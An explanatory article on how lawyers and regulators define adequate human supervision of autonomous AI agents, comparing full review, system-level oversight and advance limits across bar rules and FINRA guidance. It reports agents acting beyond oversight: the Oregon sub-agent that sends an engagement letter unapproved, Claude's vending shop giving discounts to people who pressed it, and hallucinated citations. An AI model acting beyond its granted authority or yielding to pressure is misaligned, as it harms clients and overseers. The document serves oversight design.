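# What Counts as Adequate Human Supervision of an Autonomous AI Agent

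## What it means to supervise an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as an email account or a database, without a human prompt for each step. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent told to deal with a customer's complaint may read the correspondence, look up the order, issue a refund and write to the customer before anyone sees what it has done. Supervising an agent means deciding what it may do, watching it while it works, and correcting what goes wrong. The person responsible for this is the supervisor, and the person or organisation that puts the agent to work is the deployer. In a one-person business, the supervisor and the deployer are the same person.

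Meaningful review of an AI agent requires a person with the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. Review is nominal if it is recorded but could not have changed the result. For example, a company can have an employee click "approve" four hundred times a day and keep a perfect record of every click. Meeting the requirements for meaningful review costs money, and deployers use agents largely to save money.

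Lawyers figure heavily in this subject because their regulators have written down what a supervisor owes and punish supervisors who fall short. The regulators and the courts also publish their reasoning, so outsiders can see what the supervision consisted of and why it failed. Rafael Patron, writing in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), cites two public trackers of court cases involving AI "hallucinations" (plausible inventions, such as judgments that do not exist). One lists 81 cases in the UK and the other 2,149 worldwide, and both are probably undercounts. The record is skewed toward invented judgments because anyone who looks one up will find that it is missing. Patron points out that no database records analysis that was plausible, properly cited and wrong.

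### One enquiry, seven actions

A law firm might use an agent to handle new enquiries. A building contractor emails to say a customer has not paid for some work. The agent reads the message and its attachments, searches the firm's records for conflicts of interest, opens a client file, adds the deadline for suing to the firm's calendar, researches the law, drafts a letter demanding payment, and sends it to the customer. The technology is ordinary enough that the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists autonomous client intake among its examples of what agents do.

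Suppose two things go wrong. The time limit for suing runs from March, when payment fell due, but the agent counts from a reminder invoice dated June, so the deadline in the calendar is three months too late. The firm also already acts for the customer under an older company name, which the agent did not search. Neither mistake appears in the letter, which has the right sum, the right parties and real law, so a partner who reads it closely will approve it.

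So there is no single answer to check. Several of the seven steps leave no document anyone would think to read, each later step takes the earlier ones as given, and the last changes something outside the firm. *Governing agentic AI in legal practice*, in Solicitors Journal, contrasts this with an ordinary drafting tool. If the tool gets a clause wrong, a lawyer still reviews it, but an agent may write the wrong clause, update the contract and email it to the client in one run. Routine office work also involves a chain of steps. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, describes a proposed ethics opinion that uses the example of an agent managing a lawyer's calendar. The agent might review the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify invitees and propose agendas, and the opinion treats each task as a separate risk.

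In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine shop in an office, choosing stock and setting prices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that Claude found suppliers and adjusted to what employees wanted, but lost money over the month, selling novelty metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to anyone who pressed for them. Months later, with improved models and better oversight tools, the office shop did much better, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. The paper stresses that the trouble did not lie in any single erroneous output. A manager reviewing sales one at a time might have approved most of them.

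### Before, during and after

Before an agent acts, its supervisors decide what it can access, what instructions it receives, and what it cannot do at all. The State Bar of California advises that lawyers must evaluate and limit an agent's access, because an agent may have standing access to email, client files and calendars, while a simple chatbot receives only what someone pastes into it. Instructions are less reliable than limits enforced by software. An agent told to search former company names will probably do so, but it may not. If its email tool can save drafts but has no send function, the agent cannot use that tool to send a letter, however it interprets its instructions.

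While an agent is working, a supervisor can approve its actions, monitor them or stop the agent. For approval, the agent halts at a chosen step, typically the last one before something leaves the firm, and waits for a person. For monitoring, a person follows the log of actions as it grows, or another program does and alerts someone. Stopping the agent requires a working off switch and a person who knows when to use it. All three depend on a person keeping pace with the agent, which is difficult because an agent can take a dozen consequential actions, such as sending email or modifying records, between one status call and the next, according to an article in the National Law Review.

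After the agent acts, people can review every file or a sample and correct mistakes. Fixing the calendar entry protects the contractor. Finding out why the agent picked the June date, and checking the other files it opened that month, protects everyone else. But some mistakes can't be meaningfully corrected afterwards. The wrong deadline does no harm until the true one passes, which may be years away, while the letter to the firm's own client does its damage on arrival. The right moment to supervise can therefore differ from step to step within one task. A firm that carefully reviews everything on Friday afternoon can still correct the deadline, but it has not supervised the letter, which has already reached the client.

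### The duties written for lawyers

In the United States, the starting point is the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that the American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, publishes and states adopt with or without changes. The ABA's *Rule 5.1* requires partners and managers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other complies. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers and Supervisory Lawyers* is a state version with the same standard. The ABA's *Rule 5.3* (2022) sets similar duties for lawyers who oversee nonlawyers such as paralegals, whose conduct must be compatible with the lawyer's own professional obligations. In the imaginary firm, the associate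 who runs the intake agent answers for it under Rule 5.3 (if that rule covers software, a question discussed below), and the partners answer under Rule 5.1 for how they oversee the associate.

"Reasonable efforts" is a standard of fault. It requires a supervisor to act prudently but not to guarantee the result, so an associate can break the rules without the partner having broken any. Cognella's *A Lawyer's Obligation to Supervise Their Subordinates*, a textbook chapter, notes that the ABA leaves the phrase undefined and instead recommends internal policies, such as those for detecting conflicts of interest, tracking deadlines and accounting for client money. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 5.1 Responsibilities of Lawyers Who Have Ownership Interests* calls for case-by-case analysis and suggests starting with policies that the firm trains its staff on, updates and enforces.

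Both rules also make a lawyer responsible for the other person's misconduct itself if the lawyer ordered it, or ratified it knowing specifically what it was. A partner, manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if they knew of the conduct while there was still time to avoid or mitigate the consequences and failed to take reasonable remedial action. In the example of the letter to the firm's own client, a partner who learns of the conflict an hour after the email goes out and does nothing can be held responsible under this second provision. If nobody ever checks, the provision does not apply because it requires knowledge, and the only question left is whether the partner made reasonable efforts in the first place. The faster an agent works and the fewer people watch it, the more the outcome depends on what counts as "reasonable efforts".

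The text of Rule 5.3 refers to a "nonlawyer" and a "person", which leaves it unclear whether the rule covers software. In 2012 the ABA changed the title from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance", and Meyers and Adler (2026), in *Who supervises the system?*, note that the comments to the rule then began to cover technology-enabled services. According to the ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing*, that year's revisions on outsourcing changed the commentary but not the black-letter rules. Minnesota never adopted the new title, but the comments in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants* still cover a lawyer who stores client information with an internet-based service. In 2024 the ABA's Formal Opinion 512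 applied the supervision rules to generative AI.

California reaches the same conclusion through the duty of competence. Its bar's committee observes in a footnote that this duty by itself requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents", so it matters little in that state whether an agent is a nonlawyer. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) have one guideline for supervising nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems and another for agentic AI and systems authorised to act.

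Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 also requires at least one lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion in federal civil cases. According to Richmond's *Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (2025), a lawyer who presents a paper to the court, whether by signing, filing or submitting it, in essence represents that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe it has a proper purpose and a basis in fact and law. Under the wording in force at the time of *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the signature certified that the signer had read the paper and believed it well grounded. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in that case that the signing lawyer could not leave this task to a trusted subordinate, and remarked that this departs from the usual common-law assumption that people may delegate. In *Business Guides* (1991), the Court added that even a client who signs must meet an objective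 standard of reasonable inquiry, so a sincere belief is not enough. In Florida, a lawyer's signature now also represents that the lawyer verified the legal authorities in a pleading, including any that AI produced, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*.

A duty of this sort is non-delegable, meaning that it stays with a person no matter who or what does the work. Such a duty can still be limited in how much it requires, and Rules 5.1 and 5.3 repeatedly use the word "reasonable" to set that limit. The National Law Review article confuses non-delegable with unlimited when it calls the duty to supervise under these rules "absolute".

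### Fault, and liability without it

Discipline is separate from damages. If the contractor misses the true deadline and sues the firm, the usual claim is negligence, which requires fault. Nicole Hyland, a legal-ethics lawyer interviewed for the ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations*, says such a client must prove that the case would have succeeded if the firm had not been negligent. She adds that handing work to a junior lawyer is not in itself negligent.

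Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong even if the first person was not at fault, as when an employee injures someone in the course of the job and the employer is liable. Good supervision can therefore answer a claim that the firm supervised negligently but not a claim of vicarious liability, though it makes the wrongs that lead to such claims rarer. It is unsettled how far courts will treat an AI agent's mistake like an employee's, partly because the doctrine starts from a wrong that somebody committed, and software has no legal duties. Fault-based rules are more useful for working out what adequate supervision is, because they require a tribunal to decide whether the supervision was good enough.

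### Where the comparison with a human assistant is weak

Meyers and Adler, executives at the law firm Akerman, object that an agent "has no license to lose or judgment to train". The point about the licence is weaker than it seems, because paralegals have no law licence either, and the bar designed Rule 5.3 for subordinates it cannot discipline. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Your ethical duty of supervision* (2019) notes that nonlawyers are not bound by the ethics rules or subject to professional discipline, and under the state's comments on the rule, lawyers should account for this when deciding how to supervise them.

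A paralegal has a job and a reputation to protect, and supervisors rely on this without noticing. Someone unsure whether March or June is the right date will often ask, because getting it wrong is embarrassing and may have serious consequences. Patron observes that a reader can usually spot the weak points in a junior's research note from a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph, while a note drafted with AI tends to read as finished. He describes a partner who checks six citations in such a note, finds them all genuine, is convinced by the conclusion, and signs off the note without testing that conclusion.

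The usual reasons for trusting a subordinate also apply poorly to an agent. Minnesota's comments list education, experience and reputation among the factors that determine how much care a lawyer must take with an outside nonlawyer. An agent has test results instead. A careful paralegal usually stays careful, but an agent's test results can become outdated overnight when the vendor changes the underlying model, which is why California's guidance calls for periodic reassessment. The firm also cannot shift any of the blame to the agent. ACC Docket's *GenAI and the In-house Counsel's Duty of Supervision* takes the practical view that a machine cannot be accountable, so the organisation has to decide which person is.

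There are roughly four views on what that person must do. Some think a person must check every output before anyone relies on it (full review). Others think it is enough to take reasonable care over how the firm chooses, tests, instructs, monitors and corrects the agent, without checking each output (system-level supervision). A third group would rely mainly on advance limits, which are restrictions that software enforces before the agent can act. A fourth group doubts that people can supervise an agent reliably under any of these arrangements, and would stop treating human oversight as the main safeguard.

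## The view that a person must check everything that is relied on

Supporters of full review want a person to check everything that will be relied on, but not drafts the agent discards or searches that lead nowhere. In the intake example, that means checking the conflict search, the calendar entry and the demand letter, because the firm, its client or the other side will act on each of them. California's bar has included much of this view in its advice to lawyers.

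### The case for checking everything

An agent with a low error rate can still harm the person who receives a wrong output. If each of the seven steps in the intake example is right 98% of the time, and errors in different steps are independent, all seven are right in 0.98^7, or about 87%, of enquiries, so roughly one file in eight contains a mistake. A firm might reasonably call that a good agent, but a contractor can still lose a claim because of a wrong deadline. In court, a mistake can harm more people. A judge who relies on an invented precedent may decide the case wrongly, and the other side pays its lawyers to search for a precedent that does not exist.

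Better agents weaken the argument from accuracy, but the argument from judgment would apply even to an agent that never made a factual mistake. When a customer owes a contractor money, someone has to decide whether to threaten a lawsuit, offer instalments or wait, and a letter doing any of these could be accurate. The contractor hired a lawyer to advise on that choice, and a lawyer who sends whatever the agent drafted has not made it. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar Association committee took this view, concluding that AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment".

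Only a person can sign court papers. A lawyer who signs without checking them can vouch only that the agent is usually right, which is little use to a judge who needs to know whether a particular cited precedent exists.

Most lawyers first encountered the problem through *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. A lawyer suing an airline for an injured passenger did his research with ChatGPT, which produced court decisions that did not exist, and a colleague signed the brief without checking them. Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool for help is not inherently improper, but held that existing rules require lawyers to ensure their filings are accurate.

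The duty to verify predates ChatGPT, but regulators began to state it explicitly for AI. The Florida Bar cited *Mata* in Opinion 24-1, its January 2024 opinion on generative AI. According to LaGrone (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*, the Florida Supreme Court's verification rules of June 2026 also cover people who represent themselves, and anyone who breaks them faces sanctions. The New York State Bar Association gave the verification of AI-assisted work its own guideline in October 2026.

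### California's 2026 guidance

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the state bar to consider moving its AI guidance into the official comments on its conduct rules and adding advice on agents. A working group of the bar's ethics committee, with outside experts, then watched live demonstrations of agents and rewrote its 2023 guidance, according to *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), a report to the bar's trustees. The trustees approved the new version in May 2026.

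In that guidance, the State Bar of California tells lawyers that competence requires more than catching invented results. The lawyer, not the technology, must keep control of strategy and the final judgment. Before using a system, a lawyer must reasonably understand what it can do, where its data comes from and how it fails. When using it, the lawyer must review, verify and correct what it produces, and apply independent judgment to every output used to serve a client. The committee concludes that lawyers remain responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings".

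"Decisions" is the most demanding item in that list. The intake agent decided to count from the June invoice and chose which company names to search. On a literal reading, a lawyer has to approve both decisions.

The committee is strictest about courts. Lawyers must not let an AI system file documents, communicate with the court or make representations for them on its own, and a lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court. Mohebbi and Brewer call this a direct response to invented citations and to agents that file autonomously. Outside court, lawyers may not let an agent make substantive legal determinations or give legal advice without meaningful supervision and review. They also may not set up an agent to send client information out of the firm by itself without appropriate safeguards and human review. The intake agent's letter tells the customer about the contractor's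 affairs, so a Californian firm would need someone to review it before sending it.

The State Bar of California also holds that the more autonomous a system is, the more oversight its lawyer owes. The reasoning is that autonomy removes occasions on which a lawyer would have looked at the work anyway, so someone has to restore them. Lawyers may bill for time spent reviewing and editing outputs, so under hourly billing clients pay for at least some of the checking.

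The guidance covers more than full review. The committee also writes about "supervisory controls" and "common failure modes", which are terms from system-level supervision, and it does not say how closely a lawyer must check a routine calendar entry. The guidance is also advisory, and Mohebbi and Brewer describe it as a resource for lawyers while further rules are under consideration.

### From "any output" to "all aspects"

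The bar's first attempt at a binding text came close to requiring full review. In March 2026 the committee proposed a new comment on Rule 1.1, the rule on competence, that would require a lawyer using technology to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. LawNext reported the proposal under the title *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The public had until May 4 to comment on the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

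On June 12 the committee approved different wording, which the State Bar of California published under the same title. A lawyer would have to exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of the use of technology, including inputs and outputs. The new wording narrowed the express duty to verify so that it covers only legal authorities. Lawyers who cite a case to a client or another party must check that it exists and that the citation is accurate. A proposed comment on Rule 3.3, the rule on candour, adds that lawyers may not misstate an authority to a court or take it out of context.

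Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) described the change as broadening the competence requirements. The revised wording does cover more, because a lawyer now has to think about what goes into the system as well as what comes out. But it requires less at each point. A lawyer can exercise professional judgment by deciding that a particular output does not need checking, which the March wording did not allow.

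The amendments are not in force. A second round of comment closed on August 6, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page now lists them as open for comment again until January 12, 2027. They would change only the comments that explain the rules. The trustees have to consider them, and the California Supreme Court would have to adopt any change.

The California legislature moved faster, passing Senator Thomas Umberg's Senate Bill 574 unanimously in both chambers, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for lawmakers, *SB 574* (2026), cites a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on mistaken AI output as the reason for acting. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according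 to Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (2026).

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids attorneys to "delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence" but does not define "delegate". Attorneys must take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of AI outputs and to correct errors in any material they use, but an attorney responsible for submitting a court paper must have personally verified every citation in it. Attorneys must also tell the court about their use of generative AI in any document they submit.

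Lawyers at Holland & Knight, whom Carolino quotes, point out that the citation rule covers every citation, whether it came from an AI system, an associate, a paralegal or an old brief. They read the ban on delegation more leniently, as allowing lawyers to use AI for research, drafting and correspondence so long as they stay responsible for the judgment and analysis behind the work.

California's lawmakers therefore required personal checking only for citations, where opening the judgment takes minutes and the answer is usually clear. The deadline, the conflict search and the facts in the demand letter all fall under "reasonable steps", a standard of care that does not settle how much checking is enough. The section of the code containing the citation rule also excludes discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties, although the state bar lists preparing discovery responses among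 its examples of what agents do.

### Work that Florida would keep for people

A proposed Florida Bar advisory opinion that Robert describes would instead keep some work from agents altogether. It says agents should never take depositions (question witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims, or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Clients should also be told when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer.

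The requirement for full review is a good reason to reserve depositions for lawyers. A witness answers each question as it comes, so a lawyer has no draft to approve and can't correct a badly framed question before it affects the testimony. Negotiation is less clear-cut, since an agent could prepare each offer and wait for a lawyer to send it. The better reason to reserve negotiation for lawyers is that clients pay for their judgment about what to concede.

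The general phrase about judgment will be hard to apply. Deciding whether time runs from a March due date or a June reminder and deciding which former company names matter are both legal judgments of a sort. Depending on how strictly someone reads the phrase, the agent could lose most of the intake task or almost none of it.

The bar's Board Review Committee on Professional Ethics is due to vote on the proposal in the week of December 7, 2026. If the committee approves it, the board of governors will probably hold the final vote in the spring.

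### The final product or every step

Joe Stephens thinks California's approach cannot work for agents. *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* (Stephens, 2026), a July column in the legal newspaper Daily Journal, gives the example of an agent told to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research the counterarguments on jurisdiction and draft a response. The agent plans, searches, corrects itself and writes, and the lawyer sees the response. If the lawyer checks only the response, errors in the earlier steps may go unnoticed, but retracing every step would mean doing the work by hand, and the agent would save nothing.

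Stephens is Director of Legal Solutions at Steno, a company that sells technology and services to lawyers, so a lighter duty to check would suit his employer. He also quotes the March wording, which the committee had replaced three weeks before his column appeared, but neither fact refutes his argument.

Morris (2026), a lawyer in a large firm's Los Angeles office writing in a personal capacity and without vendor backing, told the committee in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* that the June wording has the same problem. Read literally, "all aspects" could require lawyers to reconstruct computations that nobody can meaningfully inspect. But Morris also says that checking only the final output may be inadequate for risky autonomous work, and that even accurate text can be dangerous, for example if the agent left out a decisive record or relied on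 assumptions the lawyer never saw.

The intake example supports part of Stephens's argument. The letter is correct, and a partner who checks only the letter will miss both the wrong deadline and the conflict. But the most favourable outcome he describes is an exception for agents that would let lawyers meet their duty by thoroughly checking the final output. He has already conceded that such a check may not be enough to protect clients. In the intake example, the partner would avoid discipline, but the contractor would still have the wrong date.

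The other half of his claim, that checking every step means redoing it, is too strong. Finding a useful precedent may take an afternoon, but reading it takes ten minutes. A lawyer can check the deadline by opening two invoices and working out which one it runs from. When the agent has recorded something along with its source, checking it usually takes much less work than doing it.

Omissions are harder to check. To learn that the agent missed the customer's old company name, someone has to find out what the customer used to be called, which is most of the search. A research note that leaves out the leading case against the client still reads well, and a reviewer who has not researched the question may never notice. A log of the names the agent searched helps a little, but only a partner who remembers the old name can see that it is missing. The dilemma is real for omissions, and choosing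 between the wordings "any output" and "all aspects" does not remove it.

Morris would avoid this problem by tying the duty to the "material" aspects of the work. The amount of review would depend on how much the task matters, how autonomous the system is, whether its sources are traceable, whether the result leaves the firm, and what harm an error could do. Formatting would need only a glance, while a filing, client advice or any irreversible step would need a lawyer's approval first. This is sensible and probably how careful firms already behave, but it requires someone to know in advance which steps are material. In the intake example, the calendar entry looks clerical, but it is the step where an error could lose the claim.

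A defender of full review can accept everything Stephens says about lost efficiency and conclude instead that lawyers should not delegate a task nobody can check without redoing it. Lawyers could still do the work themselves and then run the agent for a second opinion. Stephens counts the lost efficiency as a defect in the rule, but much of that efficiency would benefit the firm, while the client would bear the risk of a hidden error. California's ban on autonomous filing and Florida's list of reserved work already apply this reasoning to particular tasks.

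This reply has drawbacks, including for clients. A contractor chasing a small debt may not find a lawyer who will do the whole job by hand for a fee worth paying, and a lightly checked letter from an agent could be better than no letter. The Assembly committee that analysed SB 574 accepted that generative AI, used correctly, could speed up access to justice. Stephens also predicts that some lawyers will ignore rules they find unworkable and deploy agents anyway. He gives no figures, but they have an obvious incentive to do so. If most firms satisfied a rule by clicking "approve", much of the review would be nominal. Even conscientious checking protects clients only from the errors that reviewers notice, and the experiments discussed below bear on how well reviewers notice them.

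Under this reply, the intake firm would split the job. The agent could read the correspondence, open the file and draft the letter, because a lawyer can check all of that against documents in a few minutes. It could also propose a deadline if it showed the invoice it counted from. A person who knows the firm's clients would again do the conflict search, with the agent's search as a second check.

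## The view that reasonable supervision of the whole system is enough

Partners in a firm of any size supervise associates without rereading everything they write. Partners hire carefully, train people, give hard matters to those who have handled similar ones, read some of the work and ask questions when something looks odd. This is roughly what Rule 5.1 requires by way of measures that give reasonable assurance. Supporters of system-level supervision would apply the same standard to agents. Under that standard, a firm should choose, test, instruct, monitor and correct its agent well enough that errors are rare and someone finds most of those that occur. If it does, one missed error does not make the supervision inadequate.

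Part of the argument is that checking every step would take too long. Suppose the intake agent handles 40 enquiries a day, each with seven steps, and a lawyer needs two minutes to check a step. Checking everything would take 560 minutes a day, or more than nine hours. The firm would have to employ someone to do nothing else, and few people would do it attentively for long.

Supervising the system can also reveal errors that reading outputs does not. A lawyer who checks calendar entries one at a time may correct the contractor's deadline, correct a similar one a week later, and never notice that the agent gets the deadline wrong whenever a customer has received a reminder invoice. Someone who asks why the first error happened can change the agent's instructions and add a small program that compares the deadline in every file with the earliest unpaid invoice, including files no lawyer would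 have opened.

Omissions, the hardest problem for full review, are easier to handle by supervising the whole system. The firm can collect twenty past enquiries that it knows involved a conflict, run the agent on them, and count the conflicts the agent finds. If the agent misses four, and all four involve former names, the firm knows it needs to fix how the agent handles former names.

This view gives up any promise to the individual client. The firm's low error rate is little comfort to the contractor whose claim has expired. Supporters can answer that clients never had such a promise when associates did the work, since "reasonable efforts" was never a guarantee. That is correct for the supervision rules, but a lawyer who signs a court paper vouches for that particular document, so anyone who holds this view has to treat filings as an exception.

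### A system of delegated decisions

Meyers and Adler apply the argument to lawyers. They observe that for two years the profession's discussion of AI has centred on a lawyer who asks a system a question and checks its answer. The profession built its supervision rules around people and "bounded tools", and an agent is neither. They conclude that a lawyer now has to supervise "a system of delegated decisions", not just an answer.

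In the intake example, the demand letter is the answer, and the delegated decisions include which names to search, which invoice the time limit runs from, and whether the letter is ready to send. The firm delegated all of these when it switched the agent on, probably without listing them. Supervising them means listing them, deciding which ones the agent may make alone, and checking how well it makes them.

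Meyers and Adler develop the idea in a separate Bloomberg Law article, which their firm, Akerman, summarises in *AI Strategy & Thought Leadership*. They argue that a company should govern the "configured agent", with its tools, permissions and possible actions, because governing the underlying model is no longer enough. The same model is a much bigger risk with a send function than without one. They propose a written authority charter that records who granted the agent's authority, where it ends, where a person must approve, and how someone can stop or reverse an action under way.

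The last item would be useful to the intake firm. Nobody can reverse an email that a customer has read, so anyone filling in the charter would see that the conflict search has to be right before the letter goes out. But a charter that only authorises the agent to "search for conflicts" wouldn't ensure that the search covers former company names, so someone would still have to test it. Akerman advises companies on AI governance and stands to gain from a standard that calls for charters, but the case for writing down what an agent may do is strong even without Akerman's support. The National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) likewise urges lawyers to control what an AI system may do as well as check what it wrote.

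A supervisor who has a list of the delegated decisions knows where to look, but still needs to know how closely to look. The American Bar Association's ethics committee tried to provide guidance on that.

### Matching the check to the tool and the task

The committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on July 29, 2024, when most lawyers who used generative AI (GAI) were typing questions into a chatbot. Muchman (2024), a law professor who sits on the committee, explains its view that how much a lawyer must verify "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task." Using a tool to review documents calls for more independent checking than using it to generate ideas.

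The committee expects managers to set clear policies on permitted use and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to see that people comply. Firms should train staff in how the tools work, the ethical issues and the handling of confidential data. For outside vendors, the committee refers lawyers to its older opinions on outsourcing, which recommend checking references and credentials and finding out how the vendor screens for conflicts. None of these measures requires reading every output, but Muchman describes relying uncritically on what a tool writes as "almost certainly malpractice".

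In the committee's example, a lawyer needs summaries of many long contracts. If the lawyer first tests the tool on a smaller set and finds the summaries accurate, they may not need to review the whole collection by hand. The lawyer then relies on evidence of the tool's performance instead of inspecting most of its output, which is system-level supervision on a small scale.

The committee also accepts that a tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's "prior experience" with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results. Mississippi's bar copied this passage into its own Opinion 267. The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes both bars for the passage. It describes a hypothetical lawyer who uses a legal research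 tool, thinks it performs well and has never seen it invent a case. Under the two opinions, that lawyer might check less and file an invented citation.

The article's main objection is that tools change. Vendors update models, redesign interfaces and modify safeguards, so last week's experience may not predict today's reliability. The ABA committee called these tools "a rapidly moving target", which the article considers inconsistent with trusting past experience. The article also notes that the committee cited a Stanford study in which leading legal research products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those figures are from 2024 or earlier and are a poor guide to current products. But rapid improvement also makes a lawyer's experience out of date, which supports the article's point.

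Experience with a tool also counts as evidence of its reliability only to the extent that the user checked its output. A lawyer who has used a tool two hundred times but opened the cited cases only ten times has evidence about its accuracy from those ten uses alone, however confident the other hundred and ninety have made them.

The contradiction is less serious than the article suggests. A lawyer can consistently believe that tools change and that experience with a tool counts until it changes, provided the lawyer can tell when it has changed. Most lawyers can't tell, because the product looks the same after an update.

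The two sides also agree on more than the article's title implies. The article ends by recommending that lawyers verify outputs "according to risk", which is close to the committee's principle without the allowance for familiarity. The article is right about citations, because looking up a case is quick and a lawyer gains little by skipping it. Contract summaries are harder, since reading everything could take weeks. Under the article's approach, a test on a subset could support using the summaries for a first pass. Anyone who relies on them beyond that should have tested recently, on the same matter, with the actual tool and document set, and with more care where a missed clause would do more harm. Those conditions would keep the committee's example but make it safer.

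### Oregon, Alabama and New York

Three state bars have since written about agents specifically, and none has fully adopted either view. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208, 2026) covers chatbots that lawyers use for marketing and client intake. In its example, a lawyer gives an agent the goal of engaging a new client. The agent creates other agents to gather information, draft an engagement letter and update the firm's records, and one of them decides that sending the letter would serve the goal. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes. The firm could therefore take on a client, and all the duties owed to one, without any lawyer knowing about that person.

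Much of the bar's advice concerns the system as a whole. Lawyers should investigate the vendor and any other companies whose software the vendor relies on. They should understand how to monitor and modify the chatbot's replies, and they will probably need to repeat the evaluation periodically because the products keep changing. The bar considers it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for a chatbot's autonomous actions. But it also wants the lawyer to review all of the chatbot's communications after the fact, to correct misstatements promptly. In a footnote, the bar allows trained staff to do part of this review, such as looking for conversations that may have accidentally created a lawyer-client relationship.

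Oregon's two kinds of check suit different errors. If the chatbot misstates a lawyer's experience, someone can send the enquirer a correction the next day. But if an agent sends an engagement letter, the enquirer may stop looking for another lawyer before anyone reviews it, so someone has to approve the letter before it goes out.

The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-01, asks for more before the agent acts. It compares AI to a non-lawyer assistant and advises lawyers not to use agents on client matters without a documented human checkpoint before any action. Lawyers should also define in writing what an agent may do on its own, audit its activity logs regularly, and ask vendors what safeguards and audit trails their products have. The records for each matter should show which tool the lawyer used, when and for what purpose, what it produced, and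 how the lawyer verified the output.

Two of these recommendations are hard to combine. If a person must review the work before any action, an agent can do nothing autonomously, and there is no need to define in writing what it may do alone. Taken literally, the checkpoint rule would require someone to approve opening the contractor's file, then the calendar entry, then the letter. A firm could reasonably read the rule as requiring a person to approve each type of action in advance and individual actions only where the stakes are high, but the bar does not say this explicitly. It presents the checkpoint as a best practice, while the State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* words its stricter limits on agents as prohibitions.

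The Alabama bar also reprints ten "commandments" for legal agents that Steven Cordero published on Akerman's website. One requires the agent to disclose all its sources to the lawyer, which would make checking easier. Another forbids it to hallucinate, but Cordero acknowledges that building such principles into an agent will not ensure compliance. The bar concludes that lawyers' oversight will always be critical.

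The New York State Bar Association has a separate guideline on agents, 9E. It is one of five guidelines on supervision, a group that also covers managers, lawyers who directly supervise other lawyers, and subordinate lawyers. The duty to verify AI-assisted work falls under diligence instead. This arrangement fits Meyers and Adler's argument better than it fits Rule 5.3, because it separates systems with authority to act from both human assistants and ordinary software.

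### Brokers, regulators and governments

Brokerage firms in the United States have long worked under an explicit version of this standard. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates them, requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business. Under FINRA's Rule 3110, a registered principal (a supervisor with a formal qualification) must review all of the firm's securities transactions, but the supplementary material lets firms meet this requirement with a risk-based system. A firm does not have to examine each transaction in detail if it has enough information to concentrate on the areas with the most, and the most serious, violations.

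FINRA applies the rule to AI without changing it. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, suggests that agents may need supervisory processes specific to their type and scope. A firm might consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a person in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. FINRA also suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. A lawyer who kept a similar record of versions for a research tool, with the vendor's cooperation, could tell whether past experience with the tool still applied to the current version.

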